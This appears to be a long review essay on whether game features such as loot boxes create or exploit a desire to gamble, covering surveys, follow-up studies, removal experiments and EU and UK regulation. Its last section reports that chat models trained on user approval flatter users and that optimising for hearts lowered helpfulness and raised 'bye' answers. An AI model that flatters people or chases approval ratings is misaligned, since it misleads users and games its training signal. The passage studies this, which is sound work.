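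The link may be stronger in teenagers. *Adolescents and loot boxes* (Zendle, Meyer and Over, 2019) reports an eta squared of 0.120 for the link among 1,155 people aged 16 to 18. *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People* (Wardle and Zendle, 2021) reports a British survey of 3,549 people aged 16 to 24, of whom 12.1 percent had bought loot boxes with their own money in the past year. According to a review, *Loot box engagement*, 16.9 percent of these buyers were problem gamblers, compared with 3.7 percent of the whole sample.

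The link doesn't appear everywhere. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* (Siste, King and colleagues, 2025) cites a large survey in mainland China that found no significant association. Its researchers suggested that limited access to gambling there might be the reason. If so, the link depends partly on what else people can bet on, which is consistent with any of the usual explanations for it.

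### Three explanations for the link

Perhaps people with gambling problems are drawn to loot boxes because they already like betting on uncertain outcomes, and loot boxes give them another way to do it. If so, loot boxes exploit or serve a desire that players already had, depending on whether the players are glad of the chance to bet.

Loot boxes may lead people to gamble, an idea researchers call the gateway hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, players get used to paying for a chance at a prize, and slot machines then seem familiar or attractive. This is the only explanation in which the game changes what the player wants.

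Or a third factor may cause both. People who are impulsive or lonely, or who enjoy surprises, may spend more on loot boxes and on gambling without either affecting the other.

One version of the third explanation, that problem gamblers spend too freely on everything, is fairly easy to rule out. If it were true, they would also spend more on costumes and weapons when they know in advance what they are buying. The first survey by Zendle and Cairns found only a very weak link between problem gambling and such purchases. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*, a study of a game that removed them, also provides evidence against general overspending, though its result did not hold in every analysis.

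Researchers have tested other shared traits by adjusting for them statistically. The link Wardle and Zendle found remained after they adjusted for impulsivity. According to the publisher Taylor & Francis, a study of more than 1,600 Canadian adults found that the link remained after adjusting for childhood neglect, depression and other known risk factors. *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 3,709 Canadians who gambled at least monthly and also played video games. Over half of those who bought loot boxes were at moderate risk or already had a gambling problem, compared with about a fifth of those who did not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the time and money respondents spent on other forms of gambling.

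These adjustments make it less likely that some shared traits fully explain the link, but they can't remove the effect of a trait that nobody measured, or fully remove the effect of one that a questionnaire measured badly. If five questions capture only half of the real differences in impulsivity between people, the other half still affects the data and makes loot boxes look more harmful than they are. A survey that questions everybody once also can't distinguish the first two explanations, because both predict that the same people will buy loot boxes and gamble.

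### Following players over time

To separate them, researchers need to know which came first. In *The gamblers of the future?*, Brooks and Clark (2022) tested whether young adult video game players who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to be gambling six months later. Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025) repeated this in British Columbia in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*. González-Cabrera, Basterra-González and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study with students at seven schools in Valencia, in *Loot box purchases and their relationship with internet gaming disorder*.

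| Study | People at the start | Still there after six months | Adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and Clark | 415 non-gamblers and 221 gamblers, aged 18–26 | Unclear; perhaps 200 of the non-gamblers | Other in-game purchases |
| Palmer and colleagues | 83 non-gamblers and 43 gamblers, aged 19–25 | 54 non-gamblers (65%) and 20 gamblers (47%) | Other in-game purchases |
| González-Cabrera and colleagues | 2,817 students, aged 11–17 | 2,213 (79%) | Nothing, but separate results for boys and girls |

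The figure of 200 comes from Bain, in *Loot Boxes & Gamblers*, a short summary of the study, and may not be exact.

In Brooks and Clark's study, 11.3 percent of the non-gamblers had started gambling by the second survey. Those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to start, and they also spent more on gambling. Spending on items with known contents did not predict either starting to gamble or how much people spent on it. This is the best piece of evidence for the gateway hypothesis, because these people were not gambling when the study began.

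But Brooks and Clark also found signs of the reverse. Among people who didn't use loot boxes at first, those with more mistaken beliefs about gambling (such as thinking they can influence a random draw) later spent more on loot boxes. Brooks and Clark call this evidence preliminary. It supports the first explanation, but both explanations could be true of different people.

#### The Canadian replication

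Palmer and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit and had to discard the responses of 60 percent of the 317 people who completed the first survey, including 87 who failed attention checks and 60 who were probably bots. Of the 54 remaining non-gamblers who answered again, seven (13 percent) had started gambling. This is close to the rate in the first study, but seven people are too few to conclude much about who starts.

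Each doubling of loot-box spending was associated with 31 percent higher odds of starting to gamble, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.118). The team then ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines new data with prior beliefs, using the first study's results as the prior. This gave 27 percent higher odds per doubling and a Bayes factor of 7.5, meaning that the data were 7.5 times as likely if there was an effect as if there wasn't. This is a reasonable way to pool the two studies, but it isn't an independent replication, because much of the support comes from the study the team was trying to replicate.

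On the scale Palmer and colleagues used, going from no spending to $15 a year counts as four doublings, and so does going from $15 to $255. If the 27 percent figure is right, four doublings multiply the odds of starting to gamble by about 2.6, which would raise an 8 percent chance to about 18 percent.

It is less clear what "starting to gamble" means here. The survey asked, "Do you currently gamble?", and more than 40 percent of those who said no at the beginning had gambled before, so some of the seven may have been going back to it. Palmer and colleagues' model also implies an average spending score of roughly 2.8 at the second survey, on a scale where each point is a doubling. If only seven of the 54 had spent anything, they would typically have had to spend millions of dollars each, so some people who said they didn't currently gamble must have reported spending money on gambling. The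 result for spending (p = 0.005) is statistically stronger than the one for starting, but it may partly reflect people who gambled occasionally all along.

Another weakness is that the heaviest spenders, whom this research most needs to follow, were the most likely to drop out. Across gamblers and non-gamblers, people who didn't return for the second survey had spent a median of $100 on loot boxes in the previous year, twice as much as those who did return.

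#### The Spanish students

The Spanish study is much larger and kept far more of its participants. Students who had bought loot boxes by the first survey were 2.28 times as likely as the others to report online gambling at the second. The ratio was 1.96 for boys and 3.59 for girls. Palmer and colleagues cite the study as further evidence that people move from loot boxes to gambling.

The study is weaker evidence that loot boxes lead students to gamble than it seems. Loot box buyers were already 2.87 times as likely as other students to gamble online at the first survey, in December. The ratio in May was 2.28, but González-Cabrera and colleagues appear to have included existing gamblers when they calculated it, because it covers 1,955 of the 1,989 students who played video games. If 20 percent of buyers and 8 percent of other students gambled in December, and the same students gambled in May,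 buyers would be 2.5 times as likely to gamble in May even though nobody had changed. A ratio that falls from 2.87 to 2.28 therefore doesn't show that loot boxes led anyone to gamble. Looking only at students who had not gambled by December would have been more informative.

González-Cabrera and colleagues note that they didn't test whether gambling led students to buy loot boxes. They report that girls who bought loot boxes were 10.7 times as likely to show signs of a gambling disorder six months later, but only 25 students, boys and girls combined, showed such signs at that point. The plausible range for the ratio is about 2 to 49, and the researchers rightly advise caution.

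#### Other follow-up studies

In November 2025, Grosemans and colleagues published a study that followed more than 500 Belgian adolescents for a year. Those who engaged more with gambling-like elements in and around games, including loot boxes, prize wheels and casino games without real stakes, were more likely to gamble with real money later. In a statement released by Taylor & Francis, Grosemans warned that regulation should extend beyond loot boxes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adolescents who play video games with loot boxes and other gambling-like elements* (2025), Hibai González of the University of Barcelona thought the results favored games coming first and gambling second. He also noted that the teenagers might have misremembered their gambling or adjusted their answers to suit their friends' opinions.

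Evidence on games in general is mixed. *Kid gamers to adult gamblers?* followed Irish people born in 1998 and found that online gaming at 17 was associated with 1.4 times higher odds of more frequent online gambling at 20. Computer gaming at age 9 had no such association, but hardly any nine-year-olds would have encountered paid loot boxes in 2007.

Siste and colleagues reviewed 289 publications and classed only 12 as longitudinal. All five studies of adolescents found that in-game purchases or exposure to gambling advertisements predicted later gambling problems. Of the four studies that looked for a gateway effect in adults, two found one and two didn't. One of the null results came from an experiment in which brief exposure to gambling-like rewards had no effect on how much risk people took after the game. Siste and colleagues also report that two studies tested both directions and found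 only movement from gaming to gambling. Those two studies measured problematic gaming rather than loot-box purchases, so they don't count against the first explanation.

*ANJ Study Finds 39% of French Teenagers Play Gambling Style Games* (Tupikova, 2026) reports on a more recent survey of 5,000 French people aged 15 to 17, but this survey cannot show that the games lead to gambling either.

### Why coming first is not enough

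Even a large study with no dropouts would have a problem with age limits. Nadia, another invented player, has loved games of chance since she was small. At 15 she buys loot boxes, because nobody stops her. At 19 she reaches the legal gambling age in British Columbia and starts betting on hockey. The loot boxes came first and predicted the betting, but they didn't cause it, because she would have bet on hockey at 15 if she had been allowed to.

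The comparison with ordinary purchases doesn't show whether loot boxes created Nadia's taste for chance. Palmer and colleagues argue that the results "underscore the role of *randomized* rewards" because spending on items with known contents did not predict gambling. This is evidence against the idea that future gamblers simply spend freely. But people who already like chance would also prefer random purchases, so we would see the same pattern whether loot boxes created the taste or it existed beforehand.

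Even if loot boxes do lead people to gamble, they may not create a new want. Someone might discover through loot boxes that she enjoys uncertainty, as Petra might discover a timed mode that suits her. She might also just learn how betting works. In interviews that Siste and colleagues review, players who moved on to gambling said it seemed similar to what they already did in games. Some hoped to win money to pay for more gaming, so gambling was a means to something else they wanted.

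Loot boxes could keep some people away from gambling. Siste and colleagues mention gamblers who use chance-based features in games because they consider these safer. If some people start gambling because of loot boxes and others use loot boxes instead of gambling, the two effects could offset each other, and a study could find little overall effect.

The follow-up studies make it likely that buying loot boxes predicts later gambling in young people, and fairly likely that some gamblers are drawn to loot boxes. The studies don't show whether the boxes themselves cause anyone to gamble. A company launching a new game could test this by randomly assigning half of the players to buy items in loot boxes and the rest to buy the same items at fixed prices, then surveying both groups about gambling a year later. This would be hard to justify with children, and it would need many adults because most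 people in either group won't start gambling within a year. Without random assignment, studies would improve most by measuring how much people like chance before they ever see a loot box.

### The moment of opening

In a laboratory study of players' immediate responses, *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses*, Larche, Chini and colleagues (2019; journal issue 2021) found that rarer prizes produced more arousal than common ones and a greater urge to open more boxes. Bigger wins on slot machines are similarly more exciting.

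When the odds are fixed and no prize is guaranteed, winning a rare prize doesn't change the chance of getting another from the next box. A player who already has the character she wanted has, if anything, less reason to continue. So the increased urge to keep opening boxes probably has more to do with the excitement of winning than with any calculation of what the next box is worth.

This fits the temptation explanation best. The urge came straight after the prize, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone still wanted to open boxes the following week, let alone visit a casino. It also doesn't separate wanting from liking, since people found the prizes that produced more urge more rewarding too. A strong urge to continue after a prize that gave no pleasure would be better evidence that the two are separate.

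Games can deliberately make opening a loot box more exciting. In *It's the Attraction of Winning That Draws You in*, British players described slow, theatrical openings that hint at a famous footballer and then reveal someone else. Several found these near misses particularly engaging. Some also enjoyed opening boxes for its own sake, but most of the pleasure was hard to separate from the contents and their value.

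### Who spends the most

A small share of players, whom game companies call "whales," buys most of the loot boxes. Close and colleagues (2021) combined surveys of more than 7,000 loot-box buyers and found that the top 5 percent of spenders accounted for about half of the money spent. High spending was associated with problem gambling rather than with high earnings, which suggests that whales are not mainly rich enthusiasts who can easily afford it.

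Newer research on teenagers is consistent with this. Dolan (2026), in *Free-to-play video games carry heavy financial costs for a vulnerable minority*, reports that 10 percent of adolescent players made over 60 percent of in-game purchases. These heavy spenders were more likely to have symptoms of gaming and gambling disorders, whatever their family's wealth. The study covered in-game purchases generally, not just loot boxes.

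These results make it hard to believe that loot boxes earn money mainly by pleasing wealthy fans. They fit the first explanation, that people with gambling problems are drawn to the boxes, but a shared trait or a gateway effect would produce the same high spenders. The results also don't show what each person was paying for. Someone with a gambling problem might buy a box for the thrill of opening it or because she wants a stronger character.

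### Paying for the prize or for the gamble

Game companies say that loot boxes are part of the game, because the prizes help people play. Critics say they are a lottery attached to a game. The difference has legal consequences. In 2022, a Dutch court ruled that the random packs in the football game *FIFA 22* did not need a gambling license, partly because players mostly used the contents to play. Amano and Simonov used complete records of 2.5 million players of the Japanese puzzle game to try to separate the wish for useful prizes from the wish to gamble.

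In the puzzle game, 1.5 percent of players, about 37,000 people, accounted for 90 percent of the revenue. These "whales" spent less on average than the term suggests. They bought about 315 coins each over the game's four years, which comes to between $190 and $380 at the game's prices. A few spent far more, and the largest buyer bought almost 50,000 coins, which would cost at least about $30,000.

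#### How useful the boxes were

A good character raises the chance of winning, so boxes have practical value. Players opened more of them at the harder stages, as they would if they needed help. But the value of an extra box falls sharply as a player's collection improves. Early in the game, one or two boxes raise the chance of winning a stage by one percentage point, while late in the game it takes 50 to 60. Five sets of 11 boxes, roughly enough for that late-game gain, cost 250 coins, or about $170 at the common price.

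The share of players opening a box stayed roughly the same from one stage to the next, apart from the jumps at harder stages. If people bought boxes only because they were useful, they should have opened far fewer late in the game.

#### The model

Amano and Simonov then built a model of players' choices. At each step a player can play a stage, open a box or quit for good. In simplified form, the value of opening a box is

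$$V_{\text{open}} = \theta + \rho\, y + F$$

Here $\theta$ is the direct value of opening a box, whatever it contains. $y$ is 1 if the player's last action was to open a box and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is how much having just opened one adds to the appeal of opening another. $F$ is the future value of having a better collection and fewer coins.

They estimated $F$ using the randomness of the boxes. When two players with the same collection open a box at the same stage and only one gets a strong character, the difference is due to luck. If players care about boxes because they want to win, the lucky one should play more stages, since she now has a better chance of winning. Most players did play more after a lucky draw, but the high spenders hardly responded once they had a reasonably strong collection.

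For ordinary players, almost 90 percent of the value of loot boxes came from their usefulness in the game. For high spenders, only 3 percent did, and the other 97 percent was direct value. Amano and Simonov's earlier version of the paper, *A Welfare Analysis of Gambling in Video Games*, reported the same split for high spenders. High spenders got about 90 times as much value from loot boxes as ordinary players did, but only 2.7 times as much from playing the game. Having just opened a box also increased the appeal of opening another about twice as much for high spenders as for ordinary players. In *Discussion*, Ibnat (2024), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, called the evidence convincing.

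#### What the direct value includes

The split between the two groups is so large that some of it is very likely real. The 97 percent figure is harder to interpret, because the direct value is whatever remains after the model accounts for winning stages. That includes the thrill of the draw, but it would also include the pleasure of collecting. The game had 2,009 characters, and a player trying to own them all would keep opening boxes long after her collection was strong enough to win.

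The analysis also concentrates on the game's 173 main stages, although players played more rounds in special events (121 million, compared with 97 million). If rare characters were useful in those events in ways the model left out, some of their usefulness would be counted as thrill. Amano and Simonov also grouped players by how much they had spent, and nearly all of that spending was on loot boxes, so the groups were bound to differ in how much they valued boxes. The difference did not have to be so lopsided, but a fairer test would group players by something they did before they spent any money.

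"Value" also has a special meaning here. The model estimates it from choices, so a player who opens a box because she can't stop herself looks the same as one who loves opening boxes. Amano and Simonov begin their paper with a *Final Fantasy Brave Exvius* player who spent $16,000 and describes the result as a gambling addiction. A model like this would count that player's purchases as a very large benefit. The estimates therefore measure what people want, in the sense of what they will pay for, but not how much they liked it or whether they would endorse having wanted it.

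The model supports the view that the biggest spenders pay largely for the gamble. It can't show where this desire came from, because it treats the taste for boxes as fixed within each group. The pull from one box to the next is short-term, so it looks more like temptation than a lasting new desire. High spenders may have liked gambling before they started playing, as in the first explanation, or they may have acquired the taste over hundreds of boxes. Comparing their first week with their fiftieth might help show which, though people who stay for a year differ from those who leave.

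#### Difficulty as a way to sell boxes

Amano and Simonov also used the model to predict the effects of changing the game's difficulty. Harder stages would bring in more money from high spenders, since boxes would matter more for winning, but many ordinary players would lose interest. They conclude that the company had balanced these two effects well. In the randomized experiment on easier boards, players spent slightly more when the game got easier. The two results are compatible because the players in that experiment were at risk of leaving and seldom paid for anything.

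The company had to compromise on difficulty because everyone played the same stages. Software that adjusted difficulty for each player could avoid this trade-off by making the game easier for people who might quit and harder for people likely to pay. There is no sign that this game did so, and the extra revenue is only a prediction. But both parts of the method already exist, and a system that maximized revenue would have a reason to combine them.

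## What happens when the features are removed or restricted

The most direct way to find out whether a feature shaped what a player wants is to remove it. As long as Petra's game still offers extra moves at eleven at night, the offers will keep tempting her whether or not they have changed her tastes.

A quick return to old behavior can still have several causes. The game may only have tempted Petra, without changing what she wants. She may want late-night moves as much as before and have found another game that sells them, or she may have acquired a new want that faded within two weeks. She may also resent losing something she was used to, and play less than she would have if the game had never offered it.

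A change that lasts after the offers are removed is also ambiguous, because other things last too. The player still has what she learned about the game, and she may also be at level 90 by then and have two friends who play.

The value of playing time as evidence also depends on what is taken away. Petra can play as much as she likes without the extra moves, so her playing time is still evidence of what she wants. If a law or a parental lock stops her from playing after ten, her playing time mostly shows whether the restriction works. To learn what players want in such cases, researchers need to see what the players do once the restriction ends, or how hard they try to get around it.

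### *Heroes of the Storm* without paid loot boxes

*Heroes of the Storm* is a free team game that used to sell players two kinds of cosmetic items, some directly and some in loot boxes. On March 24, 2019, it stopped selling the boxes, though players could still earn them by completing objectives. David Zendle surveyed players in the last few days of sales and again about two months later, and *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compares what 112 of them said they had spent on the game in the previous month:

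| Gambling risk | People | Average spending before | Average spending after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | $8.47 | $8.47 |
| Low | 29 | $11.37 | $6.58 |
| Moderate | 9 | $21.11 | $38.88 |
| Problem gambler | 15 | $83.86 | $48.46 |

Spending by problem gamblers fell by 42 percent, but whether the drop is statistically significant depends on the test. Because Zendle tested four groups, he required a p-value below about 0.012 instead of the usual 0.05. By that standard, the drop was not significant in a standard comparison of averages (p = 0.029), but it was in a test based on ranks (p = 0.008), which a few huge spenders can't distort as easily.

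The finding about problem gamblers rests on 15 people. Zendle excluded anyone who reported spending more in a single session than in the whole month, which is impossible, and this removed 91 people from the first survey, 58 of them problem gamblers. Some were probably answering carelessly (one claimed to have spent $30,000 in a month), but the people left may not be typical. When Zendle included the impossible answers, spending fell among both problem gamblers (p = 0.028) and low-risk gamblers (p = 0.014), but neither result would meet his stricter threshold.

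The study also had no comparison game that kept its loot boxes. People with no gambling risk kept spending at a steady rate, which makes a general loss of interest in the game less likely. But heavy buyers who knew that sales were about to end could have stocked up just before the first survey, which would make the later drop look too large.

If the drop is real, paid boxes caused some of the spending. The survey doesn't show what happened to the desire behind that spending, because it covered only *Heroes of the Storm*. A player who moved his $35 a month to another game's loot boxes, or to a betting site, would look the same in the data as one who lost interest in chance. Even after the boxes were gone, problem gamblers reported spending nearly six times as much as people with no gambling risk, all of it on items with known contents. With 15 people that figure is very imprecise, but it suggests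 that a general tendency to overspend may explain part of their behavior after all.

### Paying people to use their phones less

A stronger test would assign people at random and keep measuring after the intervention ends. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind on general phone use, with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers paid people to use Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers less. None of these is a game, so the results apply to games only by analogy.

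Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use of the six apps. The researchers then followed everyone for another six weeks:

| Period | Effect of the payments on daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with payments | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Next three weeks | −19 minutes |
| Three weeks after that | −12 minutes |

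After the payments ended, about a third of the reduction persisted at first, and about a fifth later on. For every hour people gave up while they were being paid, they gave up another 33 minutes over the following six weeks.

Allcott and colleagues interpret this as evidence of habit, meaning that people wanted to use these apps partly because they had used them recently. Habit explained only a minority of that desire, at least over three weeks, since two-thirds of the reduction disappeared when the payments stopped.

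Learning could produce a similar pattern. Someone who spends three weeks away from Instagram may discover that she doesn't miss it, or that she likes reading in bed. The experiment also didn't change the apps, so it can't show whether their personalized feeds strengthen the habit.

Participants knew about the habit, and they predicted closely how much they would use the apps after the payments ended. But they hardly acted on this knowledge. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance, and anyone who took the habit seriously would have cut down early to make the paid weeks easier. The early reduction was at most modest, about 12 percent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who pay full attention to their habits. This is discouraging for any policy that relies on warning people that a product is habit-forming.

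#### Limits that people set for themselves

The same experiment let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit once they reached it. They did not have to set limits and received no reward for doing so.

This group used the six apps 22 minutes (16 percent) a day less than the control group over 12 weeks, and the effect faded only slightly. Seventy-eight percent set limits strict enough to matter and kept them until the final weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits, which suggests they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

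Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as consuming more today than you would have chosen in advance. They estimate that such problems account for 31 percent of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is more than twice the measured effect of the limits because their model includes habit. Using an app less today makes you want it less tomorrow, which reduces use further until it settles at a lower level.

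The 22-minute figure came from an experiment, while the 48-minute figure depends on the model, including its assumption that habits fade at a steady rate. The participants were volunteers recruited through online advertisements early in the coronavirus pandemic. Adjusting the sample to look more like the American population made the estimate larger.

Unlike the experiment with easier boards, this one asked people how they felt about the change. Both the payments and the limits brought actual screen time closer to what people considered ideal, and people reported losing less sleep to their phones. The benefits were greater for those who had said beforehand they wanted to cut down. The paid group also scored higher on an index of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better, but their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't clearly change. Many people therefore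 seem to have endorsed using their phones less, even though it didn't make them noticeably happier.

### Restrictions that may not have restricted anyone

Governments have restricted games on a much larger scale, but these restrictions may often not have changed what players could do. In 2019, China limited players under 18 to an hour and a half of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, examined more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion accounts. After the rule took effect, an account was 14% more likely to show heavy play in any given week. The team had decided in advance to count only a doubling as a meaningful increase, so they concluded that heavy play had not changed much in either direction.

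The result is hard to interpret because the data did not distinguish children from adults. Suppose minors held a fifth of the heavily used accounts, and the rule cut their heavy play by a quarter. The total would fall by only 5 percent, and a general rise in gaming could easily hide that. A very large effect on minors would be harder to miss, so the study is reasonable evidence that the rule didn't end their heavy play. But minors may have borrowed their parents' accounts, and some developers may have ignored the rule. If so, the study is evidence about enforcement, not about whether children who really played less would come to want less.

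Belgium is a clearer case of failed enforcement. In 2018, its gambling regulator decided that paid loot boxes were illegal without a gambling license. In *Breaking Ban* (2023), Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022 and found that 82 still made money from randomized purchases. Some companies had complied, but Belgian players could still easily find random prizes to buy.

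Because loot boxes remained widely available in Belgium after the 2018 ban, we can't use the ban to learn whether players lose their taste for them when they disappear. For the same reason, if gambling among Belgian teenagers was the same before and after the ban, that would not be evidence against the idea that loot boxes lead to gambling.

### Messages that urge moderation

A message asking people to play less leaves them free to ignore it, so any effect comes through their own choices. *The Impact of “Use in Moderation” Corporate Social Marketing (CSM) Campaigns* (Bashirzadeh, Malek and colleagues, 2024) reports two large field experiments in a free-to-play mobile game.

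The first experiment lasted a year, and players received the message while they were playing excessively. Among people who had only recently begun to play this much, it reduced excessive play and improved the company's results. Among people who repeatedly played this much, it did not reduce excessive play, and the company's results got worse. In the second experiment, which lasted 11 days, players received messages regardless of how much they were playing at the time. On average, these messages reduced excessive play and helped the business.

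New and repeated heavy players could differ because wants become habits, or because the two groups were different from the start. Some repeated players may love the game, have thought about how much they play, and find the message patronizing. Both explanations remain possible because Bashirzadeh and colleagues could randomize who got a message but not who became a heavy player.

Moderation messages may also work better between sessions, because people find it hard to reconsider a long session while they are in it. This is only a guess, since the two experiments differed in other ways, including their length. But it fits with the simulated *World of Warcraft* reminders, which interrupted people during play and led them to play more intensively. Neither experiment shows whether moderation messages change what people want or only remind them of what they already wanted.

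### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a law that combines bans, information and switches. It would replace a 2005 directive that the Commission says predates the attention economy and in-app purchases. The new rules cover "addictive design" and "spending-maximising practices," among other things. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal and must agree to it before it becomes law.

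For games, the proposal treats loot boxes, prize wheels and card packs alike, as "paid-for variable reward systems." According to Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, the main rules are:

| Feature | Players under 18 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Paid loot boxes | Banned | Allowed, with the odds shown and a simple way to switch them off |
| Paying to win or to progress | Banned | Allowed |
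| Paid virtual currency | Off unless a parent approves | Allowed, with real-money prices shown |

Adults could also switch off features that encourage compulsive play, such as streaks and notifications they did not trigger. A draft that leaked the day before had a similar rule on loot boxes, under which companies "shall not offer paid-for variable reward systems to minors" (quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes*, 2026).

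The ban on paying to progress would cover paying to get past artificial difficulty walls, so it would probably affect the paid gates in the puzzle game from the easier-boards experiment. Another rule, described in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), concerns player models more directly. It would bar companies from using profiling to set personalized prices in a way likely to harm people they know to be minors or vulnerable.

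*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision." Consumer law already protects decisions to buy things from unfair influence. Under this definition, that protection would also cover Petra's decision to play one more round at eleven at night, even if she never spends any money.

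#### Deciding who is a minor

The stricter rules would apply if a game is directed at minors or if the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that a player is under 18. Age ratings can count as evidence of who a game is for, and industry groups say that in practice the rules would cover every game rated below 18. Petrov points out that since June 2026, Europe's age-rating body has rated games with paid random items at least 16. If the industry groups are right, these games would need an 18 rating to keep selling loot boxes to anyone in the EU.

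Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation call the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate." Germany's trade association objects that it treats a 17-year-old like a six-year-old. That objection is fair because the rule is meant to protect people who can't yet judge for themselves, although older teenagers are also about to reach the legal gambling age.

Enforcement would be stronger than in Belgium. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the Commission can currently only help national authorities coordinate. Under the proposed rules, it could investigate large cases itself and fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

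#### A chance to test the gateway hypothesis

If the ban takes effect and companies obey it, researchers could use it to test whether loot boxes lead people to gamble. They could compare 19-year-olds who spent their teens under the ban with people who turned 19 a few years earlier and did not. People like Nadia, who has loved games of chance since she was small, would gamble at 19 in either case, and they should be about equally common in both groups. Less gambling in the group that grew up under the ban would then be evidence that loot boxes cause some gambling, which the existing follow-up studies could not establish.

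Gambling can also change over a few years for other reasons, such as new advertising rules. A comparison with countries outside the EU would help, unless publishers remove loot boxes everywhere to avoid maintaining separate European versions. Researchers would first have to check that the loot boxes had actually been removed, as Xiao did in Belgium.

### The British plan

Britain has chosen to work with the industry. On December 4, 2026, the government published a four-point plan for better age checks, more awareness of the risks, clearer information, and duties to monitor and report. The responsible department, DCMS, says no child should have access to loot boxes without the permission of a parent who understands them. The industry's trade body, Ukie, agreed to push companies to carry out the plan.

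The government published a survey of nearly 2,500 children and more than 2,300 parents on the same day. Forty-five percent of the children had spent money on loot boxes, and a third of the parents lacked a basic understanding of what loot boxes are. After three years of voluntary industry guidance, the government concluded that existing protections had not been fully effective.

The 45 percent figure measures how many children the guidance failed to keep away from loot boxes, but not how many came to want them because of a game. It includes children who bought one box out of curiosity as well as those who buy them every week. The survey's finding about parents is more useful for judging the plan, since a parent's permission offers little protection if the parent doesn't know what a loot box is. Parental controls were already widely available, and most parents had heard of them.

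### What an off switch can do

The time limits in *Digital Addiction* and the switches in the European proposal both help adults keep to choices they made in advance, like Otto's Sunday plan for the week. Suppose Petra decides on Sunday that she would be better off without late-night offers. With a switch, she could turn them off then, and they would still be off at eleven on Tuesday night, when she is one move short of finishing a board. No one else would have to decide how much she should play.

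This works only if the choice Petra makes on Sunday still holds on Tuesday. If she can turn the offers back on with two taps, she can reverse that choice when she is one move short. The limits in *Digital Addiction* avoided this problem because changes took effect the next day. A game could do something similar by letting players turn a feature off at once but making them wait a day to turn it back on. The delay would be a small inconvenience to anyone who still wanted the feature a day later.

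Many people who would benefit from turning these features off might never look for the setting. Allcott and colleagues walked participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal screen time, and they expect that just offering the limits would have had a smaller effect. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European consumer group BEUC wanted companies to disable addictive design by default. That would reach people who never open the settings menu, but it would also take streaks away from people who like them and never learn that they can turn them back on.

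Companies would also have a reason to make the switch hard to find, or to ask Petra every evening whether she is sure. The proposal tries to prevent this by banning manipulative interfaces and any design that undermines the new rules. How well that works will depend on how regulators treat the many designs that are merely annoying.

A good switch would also produce evidence about what people want. After Petra has used the offers for a month, the game could ask her on a quiet afternoon whether to keep them on, and make both answers equally easy. If she keeps them, that is better evidence that she endorses them than any number of late-night purchases. The game would have to ask because people tend to leave settings as they found them, so a feature that is on by default may stay on only because nobody thought about it.

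People can't switch off a feature they don't know about. Petra can see a loot box or a streak, but she can't see how a game adjusts its difficulty or chooses her opponents. To offer a switch for these features, the company would have to admit that they exist.

A switch that turns off daily rewards also can't undo a change in what a person wants on reflection. If months of daily rewards have led Otto to sincerely believe that an evening without the game is wasted, he will leave the rewards on whether he is thinking it over on Sunday or logging in on Thursday.

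## Chat models trained on user approval

A game company can see that people are playing but has to guess whether they enjoy it, whereas the company behind a chat model can ask its users. Users can give a ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or put a heart on a message from Meta's assistant, and the company can train the next version to get more approval.

There is good evidence that chat models flatter people and that many people like it, but much less evidence that the flattery changes what people want.

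### From ratings to training

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast amount of writing, and then learns to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. ("Sycophancy" is the field's word for excessive agreement or flattery.)

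People can't rate every answer during training, so developers train a second model to predict the ratings. In the usual method, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the second model learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Training then uses the score as a reward function and adjusts the model to maximize it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now also train models on written principles and computer-generated examples, but that human feedback is still central.

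Annotators are usually paid experts who follow guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, instead used the hearts that ordinary people gave Meta's assistant, which only about one message in a thousand receives. They trained a model to predict hearts, combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and tried three versions on real users:

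| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

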